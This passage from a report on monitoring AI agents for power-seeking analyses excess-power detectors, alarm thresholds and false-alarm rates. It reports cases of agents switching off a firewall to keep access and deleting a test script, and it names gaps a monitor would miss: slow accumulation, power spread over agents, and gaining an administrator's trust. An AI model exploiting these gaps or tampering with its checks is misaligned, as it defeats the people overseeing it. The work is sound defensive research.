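| Small decision problems | POWER | An optimal agent | Depends on layout, luck and patience | Yes, on commitment | Derived |
| Savers and growing economies | Grain, capital or fish | A planner | Yes, if growth is fast enough | Usually, because of a deadline | Derived |
| Wikipedia players | Links on the current page | People | Yes, at the first click | Yes, slowly | Measured, as an average over games |
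| Mazes | POWER | An optimal agent | On routes through the middle | On the same routes | Maps computed, profile only predicted |
| Learned value functions | Estimated POWER | Robots and game-playing agents | Untested | Untested | Proposed |
| Web-browsing agents | Effective empowerment | Language model agents | At login | None reported | Measured |
| Tests for power-seeking | Labels, credits, permissions | Language model agents | In some episodes | In a few episodes | Measured, but not as a curve |

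Only the Wikipedia players show both the rise and the fall in real data, and their curve measures a count of links, averaged over many games. Nobody has recorded POWER rising and then falling along individual runs of a trained agent. Where the shape appears, the rise comes from time, luck or the layout of the environment, and the fall comes from a deadline or a commitment. Neither requires a harmful goal, so the shape can't serve as an alarm by itself.

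### A detector based on excess

A more promising detector would measure how much more power an agent has than its task normally involves. It could work like this:

1. Collect ordinary runs on one kind of task, and have people check that they are harmless.
2. Estimate the agent's power after every step, using the same method and settings throughout.
3. Average the estimates at each stage of the task to get an ordinary profile.
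4. Subtract this profile from the power estimates of each new run.
5. Raise an alarm if the difference, the excess, stays above a threshold for a set number of steps.

No one appears to have built such an alarm. Suppose an agent has to correct a price on a shop's administration site, and we estimate its power as the base-2 logarithm of the number of tools it can use. In ordinary runs, the agent starts with 8 tools (3 bits), has 32 (5 bits) while logged in, and returns to 8 after logging out. In run A, it also creates an account that gives it 128 tools (7 bits). In run B, it never logs out.

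| Stage | Ordinary runs | Run A | Excess of A | Run B | Excess of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the task | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Logs in | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Changes the price | 5 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Logs out | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Writes a report | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

A detector that looked for a rise and fall would flag the ordinary runs but not A or B. One that required an excess of at least 1 bit at two consecutive stages would flag both A and B but not the ordinary runs.

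Subtracting the profile also deals with a weakness of simpler monitors. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) turn step-by-step safety scores into alarms by applying one fixed threshold to every step. They acknowledge that this ignores any systematic change in the scores over a run. In the example, a fixed threshold would have to be above 5 bits to avoid flagging an ordinary login, and it would then miss run B.

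The closest working system also counts tools. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's power as the set of actions available to it in its current state. The software runs on the server that supplies the agent's tools. Before a tool call goes through, a language model predicts the resulting state and classifies it as safe, unsafe or critical. A state is critical if nothing has gone wrong yet but some action could cause a catastrophic failure. The software blocks calls that lead to unsafe states and withholds dangerous tools at the next step. In the paper's example, an agent with an administrator account switches off a firewall to keep its access. When the tool for doing this is withheld, the agent configures specific ports instead.

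SafeMCP learns from examples of unsafe actions and states, whereas the excess detector needs only ordinary runs. But ordinary runs may also take more access than their tasks need. If every run takes unnecessary administrator rights, subtracting the ordinary profile hides the problem. Azarm and colleagues made a similar compromise in their benchmark by tuning the judge not to flag unneeded administrator commands that were standard practice. Comparing each run with the minimum access its task requires would avoid this, but someone would have to work out that minimum for every task.

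The number of tools is also a crude measure of power, because a tool that can only read a calendar counts as much as one that can run any command. A better estimate would require one of the methods described earlier, which have their own difficulties.

### How early the alarm could come

The full rise and fall is visible only after the agent has begun to commit to its goal. An early warning therefore has to rely on the rise alone, which is small at each step for a far-sighted agent (at γ = 0.99, the expected increase is at most 0.005).

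Suppose an agent gains 0.002 more POWER per step than agents in ordinary runs do, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The excess takes 30 steps to reach three standard deviations. The sum of the excesses reaches three standard deviations of the sum after 15 steps, because the errors partly cancel. That is still more than half of the 25 turns that Azarm and colleagues allowed for a task. Detection would take longer if errors at neighbouring steps were correlated, as they probably would be.

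A sudden gain, such as a stolen password, is much easier to see. But the agent can use the password at the next step, so a rule that requires a sustained excess may respond too late. A monitor could instead assess each action before it takes effect, as SafeMCP does. It could then hold back any action that would produce a large excess, and require a sustained excess only when the gain is small.

Research on predicting ordinary failures gives some idea of how much warning is realistic. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu et al., 2026) trained a small neural network to predict from the first part of an agent's run whether it would fail its task. With a threshold meant to flag 10% of successful runs, the network caught 56% to 93% of failed runs across four benchmarks. The average lead was 0.15 to 0.39, apparently as a fraction of the run, compared with 0.03 to 0.12 for older methods. In one failed run of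 20 steps, the first alert came at step 13.

Training the network to look further ahead always produced earlier alerts, but on some benchmarks the network caught fewer failures. More of its training examples then came from steps long before the failure, where bad runs differed less from good ones. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor flagged wrong solutions to maths problems about halfway through. Both systems had plenty of failures to learn from or test on, whereas a detector of harmful power-seeking would have very few real examples.

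### Rare harms and many false alarms

Suppose an organisation monitors 100,000 runs, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector catches 90% of the harmful runs and flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 5,000 alarms, of which only 9, or less than 0.2%, would be real. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take more than 800 hours.

Catching the tenth harmful run would barely change these figures. For one alarm in ten to be real, the detector could flag at most 81 harmless runs, which is a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%.

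The same detector would look much better on a benchmark. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues counted instrumental behaviour in 5.1% of their runs. If 5.1% of the 100,000 runs were harmful, nearly half of the alarms would be real. But their tasks were designed to include tempting shortcuts, so the rate in ordinary work could be far lower.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents shows how low an alert rate may have to be. According to *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026), the company used a language model to check tens of millions of runs over the five months to March 2026. About 1,000 runs, fewer than one in 10,000, led to moderate alerts that needed human review. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests, and no run reached the highest severity level. A detector that flagged 5% of the runs would have produced around a million alerts or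 more.

### Setting the threshold

Checking a run after every step makes false alarms more likely. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that if each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one is 40.1% over 10 checks and 64.2% over 20. Errors along a power curve are unlikely to be independent, which may lower these chances. But without knowing how the errors are related, we can only say that the chance over 10 checks is between 5% and 50%.

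*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by setting the threshold for whole runs. It takes the highest score from each successful run in a calibration set and chooses a threshold that few of these scores exceed. The false-alarm rate then applies to the entire run, however many times the monitor checks it. For a power detector, the score would be the sustained excess, and the calibration set would be harmless runs.

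This requires at least 59 independent harmless runs if the threshold is their highest score and we want 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is no more than 5%. The threshold is too low only if all n scores fall in the lower 95% of the distribution. The probability of that is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. By the same calculation, the 0.08% rate from the earlier example would require 3,744 runs.

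Repeated runs of the same task are not independent in this sense. In one of Gao's tests, on a browser-based business program, the calibration data contained only 23 independent kinds of harmless task. This was too few for even a 10% false-alarm rate, so the procedure set no threshold.

Run length also matters. Azarm and colleagues' judge flagged power-seeking in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. The relationship held within the same task, although hallucination may explain part of it. Long runs therefore seem riskier, and they also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. A threshold based mainly on short runs would be unreliable on long ones.

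Sadhuka and colleagues also combine evidence from several steps. After each step, they divide the probability of the scores so far in an unsuccessful run by their probability in a successful one. If each of five scores is twice as probable in an unsuccessful run, given the scores before it, the ratio is 32. If these probabilities are exact, a successful run has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a ratio of 20, no matter how often the monitor checks.

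But estimating the ratio requires examples of both kinds of run. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred labelled runs were enough for ordinary tasks, but nobody is likely to have hundreds of real cases of harmful power-seeking. A threshold on the maximum excess requires only harmless runs and may not be much worse. In Schirmer and colleagues' maths tests, the ratio method tended to catch more wrong solutions than a simple threshold but flagged them later.

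No threshold can make up for a weak signal. Schirmer and colleagues' monitors caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, with a limit of about 30% on false alarms, when they used scores from a model trained to check maths. They caught only about 50% when they used the solver's own confidence. Existing power estimates for language model agents may be closer in quality to the solver's confidence, since some are negative when the true value can't be.

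Even a signal that ranks runs well can fail as an alarm. In another of Gao's tests, a monitor used a language model's internal activations to predict whether it would follow instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. Given one harmful attempt and one harmless one, the monitor scored the harmful attempt higher 92% of the time. But at a threshold designed for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases that included a harmful attempt, because a few harmless cases in the calibration data had pushed the threshold above all 38 scores.

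For two related monitors, thresholds intended to produce false alarms in 10% of cases produced them in 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao attributes this to a mismatch between the calibration cases and the test cases. The test also had only 38 harmful cases, short of the 40 Gao had required in advance, so Gao treats it as too small to validate an alarm. A power detector could easily have the same mismatch. If a software update gave every agent ten new tools, every run would show an excess until someone measured a new ordinary profile.

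### What the detector would miss

A search for a full rise and fall would miss an agent that keeps accumulating power. The excess detector could catch it, but only if the agent gathers power noticeably faster than usual. Updating the baseline with recent runs makes such an agent harder to catch. If agents' access grew by 2% a month and the baseline rose with it, no run would stand out, even though access would double in about three years.

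Some agents have all the access they need from the start. In Azarm and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.2 struggled for 15 turns to set up a server for storing code, then deleted the script that tested its work. It needed no new permissions to do this, so a count of its permissions would have stayed flat. For such agents, the important decision is how much access to grant at the start.

Power can also be spread over several agents or runs. Twenty agents might each hold slightly more access than usual, with none above the threshold. Or one run might leave a program or password in a shared folder for a later run to use. *SysAdmin* kept the same machine and conversation across ten tasks so that a model could store tools for later tasks.

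Summing the excess over all the agents that share an account or an owner would help, but a group's power does not always equal the sum of its members' power. For example, if two agents each have half of a password, they can use it only together. A detector would have to estimate what the group could do, and someone would have to decide in advance which agents belong to the group.

Finally, an agent can hold power through other people's beliefs. If it persuades an administrator to approve whatever it asks for, its own permissions don't change, but it can now do almost anything the administrator can. Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over what others believe and decide. POWER could in principle capture it if the description of each state included the administrator's trust, but a monitor has no reliable way to observe trust.

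Song and colleagues also point out that more options are not always better. In a salary negotiation, one strong job offer may be worth more than several poor ones. An agent could likewise give up many minor permissions for one decisive advantage, which would lower a count of its options.

### Uses that survive

Despite these limits, a measure of power could detect what a list of forbidden acts would miss because nobody anticipated it, such as an agent using a harmless-looking tool that happens to reveal passwords. The measure also doesn't require knowing the agent's goal. Administrator rights are useful whether an agent's goal is to make paperclips or thumbtacks, so the same detector could work in both cases. Song and colleagues accordingly suggest using their estimates to track an agent's control over its environment during deployment.

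Tarsney's result that some positions can't be ranked without knowing the agent's goals limits this advantage but does not remove it. Some gains add options without taking any away. An agent that obtains an administrator password can still do everything it could do before, so it has at least as much power whatever its goal is. The detector is reliable for gains like this, but much less so when an agent trades one set of options for another.

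The best use of the curve may be to choose runs for people to read. Reviewers could sort runs by excess and read from the top for as long as they have time. This does not require a guaranteed false-alarm rate, and a false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time instead of interrupting useful work. In the earlier example, reviewers who read 5,000 runs at random would have about a 40% chance of finding any harmful ones, while reviewers who read the 5,000 or so flagged runs would find nine.

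OpenAI uses a weaker signal in a similar way. Its alignment blog reports that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Language models then examine such conversations and group the problems by theme. Doubling the chance of finding a problem helps when problems are common, but adds little when they are rare. If 10 in 100,000 runs were harmful, it would raise the expected number of harmful runs in a sample of 5,000 from 0.5 to 1.

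Reviewing flagged runs doesn't show how many harmful ones the detector missed. Checking a sample of the unflagged runs doesn't either, since 1,000 of the 95,000 in the example would have only about a 1% chance of including the one harmful run it missed. IT Brief UK reports a similar problem at OpenAI, which needs more targeted tests before it can confidently measure how often its monitor misses misbehaviour in real use. For a power detector, such tests could include planted runs in which an agent deliberately gathers access slowly, shares it with other agents or wins someone's trust.

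A power curve could also help after an incident, when early warning no longer matters. Investigators could use it to find the steps at which an agent gained access or did something hard to undo, and read those parts of the record first. Developers could also compare the average excess of two versions of an agent on the same tasks. Averaging over thousands of runs reduces random errors. If the new version consistently held more access than the old one, they could look for the cause before releasing it.

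A plain log of each agent's tools, accounts and permissions is a simpler alternative for all of these uses. Gao argues that anyone who proposes a monitor should compare it with a strong alternative that uses information available at the same moment. In the planted-instructions test, adding internal activations to a monitor based on visible text did not improve its detection. Nobody has yet made such a comparison for a power curve. To improve on the log, the curve would have to find harmful runs that the log missed, such as those in which an agent gained control by combining tools it already had.
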